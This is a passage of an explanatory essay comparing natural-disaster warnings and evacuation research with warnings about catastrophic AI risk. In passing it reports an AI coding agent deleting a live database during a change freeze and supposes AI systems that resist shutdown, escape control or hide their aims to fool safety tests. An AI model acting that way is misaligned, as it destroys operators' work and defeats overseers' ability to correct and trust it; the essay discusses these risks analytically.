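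Much of the difference came from the storms. Both reached category 4, but *Why relatively fewer people died* (Paul, 2009) attributes part of the lower toll to how long Sidr and its surge lasted, when and where it came ashore, and the embankments and varied ecology of that coast. Mangrove forest absorbed some of Sidr's force. The very low death tolls since then come from weaker cyclones. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026) notes that Sidr is the only category 4 storm to strike the country since 1991. According to ReliefWeb's *Bangladesh* appeal for Cyclone Remal, about 808,500 people went to shelters in May 2024, but the highest wind speed was 111 km/h, roughly half of Sidr's. Nobody knows how many people would die today in a storm like the one in 1970.

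In *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh*, Haque, Hashizume and colleagues say they believe that shelters, embankments and awareness programmes have saved millions of lives, but concede that no scientific evidence shows the precise effect of any of these measures.

Comparisons between villages are more informative than the national totals. Char Khali had a shelter at its centre, but nobody announced the warning for Sidr there. Nobody used the shelter, and 74 of the 1,043 residents died. In Pirojpur district, most people heard the warning, but the shelters were about five miles apart and 85% of those surveyed stayed at home. Across all the villages Paul studied, 52% of households within a mile of a shelter left, compared with 8% of those farther away.

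Deaths in the 1985 cyclone followed a similar pattern. *Cyclone Deaths in Bangladesh, May 1985* (2012) compares two badly hit islands. Families in the study lost 40% of their members on Urir Char, which had no shelters, and 3.4% on Sandwip, which had at least eight. The sea may not have hit both islands equally hard, so shelters may not explain the whole difference.

Normalcy bias appears in these interviews. One man assumed that Sidr would go west and hit India, and called this "wishful thinking". But about 17% of those who stayed had gone to a shelter and turned back, often because it was full, and many others had none nearby. The richest households were the least likely to leave because they had strong houses, where they also took in their neighbours. A nearby shelter also does little for someone who thinks the warning is false. Nearly 19% of those who stayed blamed a false tsunami warning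 two months earlier, for which more than a million people had left their homes. Only 37% of all respondents said they had trusted the Sidr warning. Trust was the best predictor of leaving, though people who had left may have remembered trusting the warning more than they did.

### Drills and household campaigns

In the years before the tsunami of March 11, 2011, the engineer Toshitaka Katada used school drills to teach children in Kamaishi, Japan, to run for high ground at once, without waiting for adults, and not to trust the hazard map. Nearly 3,000 pupils in the city survived, including all those who were in the schools' care. Some ran to the agreed meeting place, judged it too low and kept climbing. At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, the emergency manual named no usable place to go. Teachers kept the children in the playground for most of an hour while debating what to do, and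 74 pupils died.

People can also learn the wrong thing from drills. Residents of one Kamaishi district had practised going to a nearby disaster centre, because the official refuge was a steep walk and the organisers wanted more people to take part. Many went there on the day of the tsunami, and the water killed well over 100 of them. They had learned to go to a particular building, rather than to get as high as they could, as Katada's pupils had.

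People retell these cases because they are striking, so they are weak evidence about the average drill. Household campaigns are easier to test. David Eisenman and colleagues randomly assigned Latino residents of Los Angeles County to either a small discussion group led by health workers or a brochure sent by post. Three months later, among households that had started without a family communication plan, about 70% of those assigned to discussion groups had one, compared with 42% of those sent the brochure. The gap for emergency water was similar, at 93% against 67%. All of these results were self-reported, and no earthquake tested whether the plans worked.

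National campaigns seem to achieve much less. The US government has urged households to prepare since 2003, but in its own surveys the share who had taken the recommended steps hardly changed between 2007 and 2012. About four in ten had discussed an emergency plan at home. People can easily put off acting on a message sent to everybody, whereas someone in a discussion group has to tell her neighbours what her family will do.

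### Evacuation messages with a plan

Few people in Ukraine had prepared for the Russian invasion. *Evacuation Decisions* (Zaika, 2023) describes a survey of about 2,000 residents of the ten worst-affected regions, in which only 28% had expected the attack and only 15% had even a rough plan for where to go. Of those with a plan, 59% left their city in the first five months, compared with 36% of the rest. Zaika points out that people already inclined to leave may have been the ones who made plans.

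In an experiment in the same July 2022 survey, each participant read one of ten evacuation messages and rated from 0 to 10 how well it would convince people in their city to leave. Some messages stressed the lives that leaving would save and others the risk of dying, and some mentioned worsening living conditions or the benefit to the army. Half of the messages also gave a plan, with free buses from a stated place, departure times and a number to call for a seat.

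None of the arguments did better than a plain notice, but the plan helped. In *Saving Lives During War*, Pompeo (2025) reports that messages with a plan scored about 5% higher. She says that this "dramatically improves" a message, which is too strong for a difference of that size. She also calculates that a 5% rise in evacuation would move 17,500 more people to safety from the part of Donetsk region that Ukraine held. The experiment can't support that number, because participants rated a message for other people and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone evacuated.

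The rest of the survey supports the general point better. About 82% of respondents saw a real risk of death or injury from missiles, and Zaika found no consistent sign that those who left had been more aware of the dangers. Most of those who stayed evidently did so for reasons other than disbelief. People who were offered transport early in the invasion were 12 to 18 percentage points more likely to leave.

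An official plan may be most useful to people who have no plan of their own. Martinez, Pompeo and colleagues found in *Nudging Civilian Evacuation During War* that a personal plan and an official one acted as substitutes, so each added less where the other existed. Members of the team took the results to officials in Donetsk, who began to tell families where they would live and how much money they would get. The officials said this persuaded several families who had previously refused to leave, according to the University of St. Gallen's *How to best evacuate civilians during war* (2025).

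### Texas, July 2025

Early on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River in central Texas rose quickly and killed more than 100 people, most of them in Kerr County. The National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m. The county did not send its own phone alert until 5:01 a.m.

The Texas Tribune (2025) obtained Kerr County's emergency plan, which set out who was to take charge and how to communicate with the public, and found that officials apparently had not followed parts of it. The emergency coordinator was ill and had taken the previous day off. The county judge, who heads the local government, was at his lake house near Austin. Under the plan, the most senior commissioner should have stood in for the judge, and someone the judge had designated should have stood in for the coordinator (The Texas Tribune, 2026). State investigators found no evidence that anyone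 from the county had joined a state call about the weather on July 3.

At Camp Mystic, a summer camp on the river, 25 girls and two counsellors died. The director also died while trying to rescue campers. The Miami Herald reports that the investigators concluded the camp had ample time to evacuate. According to FOX 4's *New report details key failings by Camp Mystic during deadly 2025 floods*, the camp had no written emergency plan that met state requirements. One investigator, Michael Massengale, said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that when the flood came "it may as well have been no plan at all".

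The volunteer fire department of Comfort, downstream in the next county, had recently improved its sirens, and residents knew that a long flat tone meant leave. Nobody in Comfort died, though the sirens were not the only reason. The water reached the town hours after it hit the camp, so residents had more time. The department had also connected the sirens to a gauge in a nearby creek so that they would sound at a set water level even if everyone in charge was asleep, whereas Kerr County's plan depended on somebody being awake to start it.

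### Plans for an AI emergency

An AI emergency could be a cyberattack run largely by AI, the failure of a system that hospitals or banks depend on, or a system that operates outside anyone's control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to such threats, and draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue for emergency protocols for loss of control in particular. Less than a year later, Gruetzemacher (2026) still found very little work on what to do once a system has escaped.

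Governments have started with cybersecurity. In June 2024 CISA, the US agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure, held the first federal exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours talking through an attack on an AI-enabled system. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for agencies to add AI to their existing procedures for handling cyber incidents. These steps are sensible, but they are quite far from a plan for handling an AI system that resists being shut down.

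The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation of unusual crises. Afterward, one participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all, but he still thought the workshop was a valuable starting point. It is hard to say whether such exercises improve a later response. A 2017 review of research on emergency exercises in health care, by Elena Skryabina and colleagues, found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies had checked how they did in a real emergency.

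If-then commitments, which both states and developers can make, come closest to Comfort's gauge. They set the response before anyone has a product launch to protect. A company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has safeguards against that use. The company then has to test often enough to detect the capability in time. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

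One such rule took effect a year later, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and more filtering of questions about weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not confirmed this. Acting on that possibility makes sense under the cost-loss rule, since unneeded filters do far less harm than failing to stop a weapon.

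These commitments are weaker than a gauge because a developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result, whereas nobody in Comfort can dispute the water level. The developer can also change the rule. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A state could fix the trigger in law and have someone other than the developer do the measuring, but a government under commercial pressure can change its rules too.

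### What a household, a firm and a ministry could prepare

A household can do little about a rogue AI, but it can prepare for smaller problems AI might cause. Relatives can agree on a password in case someone imitates a family member's voice and asks for money. Some cash, water, a battery radio and a list of phone numbers on paper would help if an attack took down payments or power. Most of this is ordinary advice for storms, so it is useful even if no AI emergency comes.

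A firm needs to know where it uses AI, who may switch each system off, and how staff would work without it. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, points out that engineers can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong. It therefore recommends that firms write a short-term containment plan for every system before deploying it, covering what to do with the system while engineers investigate. The Global Resilience Federation's *AI Interrupted* (2026), a free online exercise in June, let organisations practise maintaining a minimum level of service during a disruption.

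A ministry has to settle who makes decisions and who takes over when that person is ill or away. It needs contacts at the main developers and data centres who can be reached at night, legal authority to have an AI system isolated, and draft messages that tell the public what to do. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that planners tend to prepare for the risks that come to mind first, and suggest drawing up a long list of possible risks before choosing among them. The ministry could then hold an unannounced exercise on a holiday weekend with its leaders absent, the kind of exercise from which Kerr County might have learned a good deal.

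### Whether such planning is idle

If advanced AI killed everyone, there would be nobody to help and no aftermath, which is the last of Omer and Alon's stages. A plan for that event therefore seems to be only for show. Worse, it might lead people to think the danger is under control.

People usually reply that smaller emergencies are likely to come first. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and people can still respond at most degrees. Some small emergencies have already happened. In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

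Preparing for events like these can pay for itself. Suppose a plan costs $1 million a year, and each year there is a 10% chance of an AI incident that would do $100 million of damage. If the plan cuts that damage by a fifth, it saves an average of $2 million a year, twice its cost, even without counting the risk of extinction.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A capable system that hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped might cause no useful small emergency beforehand, and practice with broken databases would be poor training for it. Preparation for that danger helps only if it takes effect before the system is built or released, as if-then commitments can. These commitments can be worthwhile without the aftermath of an emergency, but only if they rely on a test that the system can't fool.

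Plans for small emergencies can also make people feel safer than they are. About 10% of those who stayed at home during Sidr told Paul they had relied on the embankments. Many of these were in poor repair, and none was certain to hold back a surge of up to 20 feet.

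## How a warning about AI differs from a storm warning

As Cyclone Sidr approached Bangladesh, forecasters followed it by satellite, volunteers led people to shelters, and older villagers remembered earlier cyclones. People who hear that AI might kill everyone have nothing comparable to rely on. Nearly all the findings so far come from dangers like Sidr, and several look weaker when applied to catastrophic AI risk.

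| Feature | Storm warning | Warning of an AI catastrophe | Earlier finding that this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A weather service or emergency agency | Mostly scientists, campaigners and AI companies | It mattered little which agency sent an alert, since people trusted them all |
| Probability | Forecasters broadly agree | Experts range from almost zero to near certainty | The cost-loss rule says when to warn, given a probability |
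| Place and date | A county, within hours or days | Everywhere, at an unknown time | Maps and short notice strengthen the response |
| Past cases | Thousands | None | People who know a hazard check less before acting |
| Feedback | Within hours | None for years, and perhaps nobody left to learn from it | False alarms may erode trust |
| Action | Take shelter or leave | Mostly political | Clear instructions and efficacy lead people to act |
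| Warner's interests | Forecasters want to avoid blame | Companies sell AI, and campaigners need support | People who trust a warning are more likely to leave |

The most important difference is probably that the public can do little in response to a warning about AI. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the instruction on what to do did more harm than leaving out any other part of the warning, and frightening messages seem to work best when people can do something effective. PauseAI suggests writing a letter, joining a protest or giving money, but one letter changes very little, and its writer will never find out whether it helped. A minister or the head of an AI laboratory can do much more, so the disaster findings may apply better to warnings aimed at people like them than to warnings aimed at the public.

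Research on tornado warnings is hard to apply to AI because warnings about AI lack the same feedback. Forecasters can calculate a county's false alarm ratio only because each tornado warning ends within the hour and they can check what happened. Someone could hear a thousand warnings about AI before any proved true or false. They might well tire of the warnings, as many Ukrainians tired of air raid sirens, but they would have no track record by which to judge the people issuing them.

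Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people may underestimate unprecedented global risks because nobody can remember an event that wiped out humanity. That seems plausible, and it would hold however large the risk was, since such an event would leave nobody to remember it. Experts on AI risk also lack past cases to check their judgment against, whereas a forecaster who doubts her feeling about a storm can look up what similar storms did.

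Governments now warn about some narrower AI dangers. In June 2026 the intelligence partners of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered cyberattacks, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. Both warnings had a rough date and an audience that could act on them. No agency issues a similar warning about losing control of AI.

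The interests of people who warn about AI are harder to judge than those of storm forecasters. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Such a company might exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. PauseAI responds to accusations of hype by pointing out that many of the people giving warnings are scientists with nothing to gain, and that the companies were almost silent about the risks until May 2023. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, goes further and treats warnings from the people who build AI as especially strong evidence. That argument would be more convincing if those people had to give something up to issue a warning, but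 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement about extinction and went on building more powerful systems.

Bean and colleagues found that unfamiliar dangers need more explanation. This matters more for AI than for storms, because very few people have any picture of how an AI system might kill them.

### Whether doubt about AI is a bias

PauseAI has a psychological explanation for most kinds of doubt. It says that people feel uncomfortable when an idea clashes with their beliefs, and find it more comforting to decide that the scientists are paid by big technology companies or belong to a cult than to believe them. No doubt some people do reason like this, but the explanation fits doubters equally well whether their arguments are good or bad. A sceptic could likewise say that campaigners believe in the danger because it gives their lives a purpose.

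Normalcy bias is a kind of underestimate, and nobody can show that a person underestimates a risk without knowing roughly how large it is. Experts dispute the size of the risk from AI, so calling doubters biased assumes what the people issuing the warnings need to prove.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, gives a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years, according to The Ethics Centre. Yann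 LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, has put the chance below 0.01%. At the other extreme, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, say in *The Problem* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe.

Discussion doesn't seem to bring people much closer to agreement. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) argued about such risks for months, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts knew more about AI, but they may have chosen the field because it worried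 them. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a year or two. All these figures predate the advances of 2026, and opinions may have shifted since.

Not all doubters expect life to go on as normal. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not from the technology itself. Someone who expects a few companies to use AI to gain enormous power is predicting a different disaster, so "normalcy bias" describes her poorly.

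Researchers can still find bias without knowing the true risk, for example by checking whether people's answers are consistent. In an earlier survey of 352 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the group gave even odds of this within 44 years. Others were asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, and their answer was 121 years. The second group had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their answer later, but a gap of 77 years still suggests that many were guessing.

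Readers can also check whether doubters know the arguments they reject. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. That suggests some of the doubt is uninformed, though people who already worry about AI read more about it.

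Some people have also explained why they themselves were slow to worry about AI. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, who said it is very hard for a person's ego to accept that the thing he has worked on for decades might be very dangerous. His account is better evidence than an outsider's guess about his motives, but it concerns professional pride, which most of the public doesn't have at stake.

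### When a small chance is enough

People who warn about AI have a good reply that doesn't depend on calling anyone biased. PauseAI argues that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million people. Under the cost-loss rule, a loss that large can justify a warning even at a very low probability. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, multiplied by 8 billion, gives about 30 million expected deaths. On this view, much of the disagreement between someone who estimates 0.4% and someone who estimates 10% doesn't affect whether to take precautions.

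The reply is strong for cheap precautions. If a testing programme cut a 0.38% risk by one hundredth, it would save about 300,000 lives on average, and few safety measures do so well. A person who accepts those numbers and remains unconcerned is making a mistake, but it isn't normalcy bias. PauseAI calls it scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little more about a thousand deaths than about a hundred.

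The argument is much weaker for precautions with serious downsides. A long pause in AI development might delay medicines, and if only some countries paused, a less careful developer might take the lead. These harms could also include millions of deaths, so they belong in the same calculation. The benefit is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much of the risk a pause would remove.

The basis for the 0.38% is also open to question. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can count past cases for storms and calculate from accepted theory for asteroids, but they have neither for AI extinction, so their estimates are personal judgments expressed as numbers. If someone's 1% estimate is enough to justify a warning about any imaginable catastrophe, governments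 will have an endless list of warnings to issue.

This objection seems right about the precision of the numbers, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, since that would also be a personal judgment. A median estimate of 5% from thousands of researchers is reason enough to study the risk further and take the cheaper precautions, but it's a weak basis for measures that would be worthwhile if the risk were 10% and disastrous if it were 0.1%.

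### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the clearer sign many people would prefer to wait for will not come. He uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean AI with broadly human abilities.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reacted. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm while watching the others and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

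He argues that a fire alarm works because it frees people from this embarrassment. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. If people stayed put only because they thought a fire unlikely, they should be even less willing to leave for an alarm than for smoke.

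Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI will produce warning signs but never a clear alarm. Experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Progress also depends on what the leading team knows, so everyone else tends to think the goal is further off than it is. Tools also improve, so a task that takes months of hard work today may take a student a week in five years.

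People can also dispute how much each AI achievement shows about progress toward AGI. The first impressive things computers do usually turn out to need less intelligence than people thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about AGI. Anyone can make the same argument about the next success, sometimes correctly.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. An AI system soon scored 70%, and others passed 90% in 2019. He concludes that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from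 any model of how AI would progress. He says the same of most claims that AGI is near.

### Grace's answer

Grace (2021) replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even fires don't have fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense, because people often ignore the alarms they hear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and moved quickly once a warden in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died in the 1979 fire at the Woolworths in Manchester, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals.

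Grace thinks alarms have more ordinary uses, such as waking people who are asleep and signaling that someone in authority expects everyone to go outside. Grace's account fits the disaster research better than Yudkowsky's does. The people in the second film, like the volunteers who read an alert without an instruction, knew something was wrong but didn't know what to do.

She also doubts that embarrassment explains the smoke experiment. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure when they believed that others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see them. The students who stayed in the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, smog or, in two cases, a truth gas. They may have been hiding their fear from themselves, or they may have treated their two companions' calm as evidence that there was no danger,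 which is often sensible.

The lack of an alarm for AI matters less if people don't need one. Grace argues that worry usually spreads step by step. For example, one person mentions a smell, another sniffs the air, and a third goes to look. She thinks societies do the same. No single event forced everyone to agree about damage to the ozone layer. A few scientists worried about it, others investigated, and after the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, countries began to ban the chemicals responsible.

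Events since then have fit Grace's picture better than Yudkowsky's, at least on how concern spreads. As Yudkowsky predicted, no achievement has settled the argument, but he also expected the social pressure against speaking up to last until very near the end, and hundreds of AI scientists signed a public statement about extinction in 2023. *Warning shots*, an essay from 2026, describes concern growing steadily over more than 15 years and very fast since the start of that year, though this is one writer's experience. Concern may still be growing too slowly, and Grace herself expected society to act on AI too late.

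Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms. Engineers choose how much smoke should trigger one, and a building's managers decide in advance that everyone must go outside when it sounds. The person who writes that rule long before any fire doesn't look frightened. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds early and getting authorities to agree on what should happen when a system reaches them. If-then commitments are an attempt at this.

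### Sleepwalk bias

People who warn of a disaster can underestimate how much others will do to avoid it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. For example, Marx expected the ruling classes to let a revolution happen, and some people expected computers to fail in 2000 as if no engineer would work on them beforehand. Sleepwalk bias resembles abnormalcy bias, but it concerns what people do before a disaster rather than how they cope during one.

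Schubert suggests two causes. It's easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. People also confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

If the chance of a catastrophe is 20% when governments do nothing and 2% when they act, and there is a 70% chance that they will act, the overall chance is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. Someone who warns of a 20% risk and a forecaster who says 7.4% seem to disagree, though they may accept all the same estimates. If the warning then raises the chance of action to 90%, the overall chance falls to 3.8% and the forecast is out of date. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* sensibly concludes that people should make more conditional predictions. Most surveys don't separate the risk without action from the chance of action, so some of the spread in expert estimates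 may come from different guesses about how society will react.

People disagree about how society would react to a serious AI incident. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* quotes a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, in which a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and the public forgets about it within days. Schubert found this implausible and expected people to be far more alarmed. *Warning shots* agrees that people can respond without a catastrophe, noting that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. A reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional, so only something vivid will change them, though a good enough story might be enough.

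*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view. It dismisses as fantasy the idea that a large shock would make the world act sensibly, and considers the muddled response to COVID a likelier model. Bengio uses Schubert's metaphor in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he fears that society could "sleepwalk" into a catastrophe that many people knew was possible. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, is now more optimistic because society pays more attention to the risks, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*.

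Famous cases can't settle whether people act in time on warnings of slow disasters. Y2K supports Schubert, and Valencia, where officials had a red warning all day, supports Bengio. A fair test would record such warnings as people make them and count how often others acted soon enough. Until someone does that, sceptics can accuse warners of sleepwalk bias as easily as warners can accuse sceptics of normalcy bias, and neither accusation is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

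### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A warning about AI is closer to an asteroid warning than to a storm warning, because no asteroid has destroyed a city in modern times and the warning can come years ahead. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Within a month, astronomers estimated that it had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a formal notice on January 29 because the estimate had passed the agreed threshold of 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and had fallen to 0.004% six days later.

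The estimated chance of impact rose and then fell because observations improved, not because anyone had made a mistake. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the line is 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth lies on it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and it still includes the Earth, the chance rises to about 3%. Usually, further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to almost zero.

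Astronomers had prepared the public for 2024 YR4's rating to fall to 0. They grade asteroids on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. 2024 YR4 reached level 3. According to the published description of that level, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than a decade away, but new observations will most likely bring the object down to 0. Anyone who had read this could see the drop as the expected outcome rather than a false alarm.

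Astronomers calculated the 3.1% from an orbit, rival agencies reached almost the same figure, and everyone knew which observations would settle the question. The median researcher's 5% for AI is higher and concerns everyone on Earth instead of one city, so AI looks more urgent by the numbers alone. But the 5% is the middle of a very wide range of opinions, and no comparable observations will settle it by next month.

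AI companies have graded scales, but these measure what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. According to Axios, when OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, it at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. The level was therefore tied to a response, like the asteroid network's 1% threshold, but it was assigned by the same company that sells the model.

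### The cryptography warning and the extinction statement

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) published a joint warning that is much closer to what disaster researchers recommend. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged everyone to move to post-quantum standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. They promised to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner.

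Government agencies had already backed the warning. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the country's most sensitive networks, some of whom already faced a January 1 deadline, to "immediately accelerate" the change. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies gave the same advice. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, called for urgent action, and its chief technology officer told journalists that the discovery was new and valid.

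Measured against Mileti and Sorensen's five elements, the warning is good on what to do and who is speaking, fair on when, and poor on the hazard itself. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods because attackers would use them, so readers had to infer which algorithms were affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the advice covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common cryptographic methods.

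The first days also brought some confusion, because Anthropic had published unrelated research on possible attacks against the newer standards two days before the NSA's announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes how the NSA's silence about details left it unclear whether the two were connected. Security specialists spent several days milling. They also had to make sense of officials who said both that there was no immediate threat and that the matter was urgent. Both can be true when a repair takes years, but explaining why takes more than a line.

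Outsiders can't check the discovery because the code is secret. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), written about earlier findings, explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Without the code, the public has to trust the agencies, and the British agency learned of the discovery from its American partner. Still, the agencies don't sell AI models, and the companies are paying to replace their own systems, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

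The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement on May 30, 2023 that has almost none of these features. In one 22-word sentence, its signatories wrote that lowering the chance of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement included no probability, date, explanation of how extinction might happen, or instructions on what to do.

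As a warning, the statement would fail nearly every test in the disaster research, but the Center's purpose was to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. That is close to what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm does. In Omer and Alon's scheme, a public admission of this kind belongs to preparation. A longer text that gave a probability and proposed a policy would have lost many of the signatures, because the signatories disagreed about both.

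The cryptography warning could be much more specific because mathematicians had found a definite flaw and engineers already had a replacement. Nobody has found an equally definite flaw in AI that leads to extinction, and there is no safe version of advanced AI that everyone could switch to by the first half of 2027. People warning about AI can be that specific only about the parts of the danger for which they have something similar, such as a test that a particular model has failed and a safeguard that its developer could add before release.

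## What tests and polls show about AI warnings and the public

Researchers who test AI warnings have measured four outcomes, since a warning like the 2023 extinction statement can't be judged by how many people took shelter. The outcomes are belief (how likely people think a catastrophe is), concern (how much it worries them), policy support (which rules they would accept), and action (whether they do anything about it, such as writing to a representative). One can change without the others. For example, a reader may raise her estimate of the danger from 1% to 10% after reading an article but take no action.

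### What a single warning changes

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that wants the danger to be better known, ran some of the earliest tests in 2023. It had American and Dutch participants read articles or watch videos about AI and extinction, and asked them, before and after, which events were most likely to wipe out humanity. More of them named AI afterwards. But they had just read or watched something about AI, so it was fresh in their minds, and their answers are poor evidence of what they believed a week later.

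Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a much larger test in 2025. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as biased decisions), or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about that threat without reducing their concern about present harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did.

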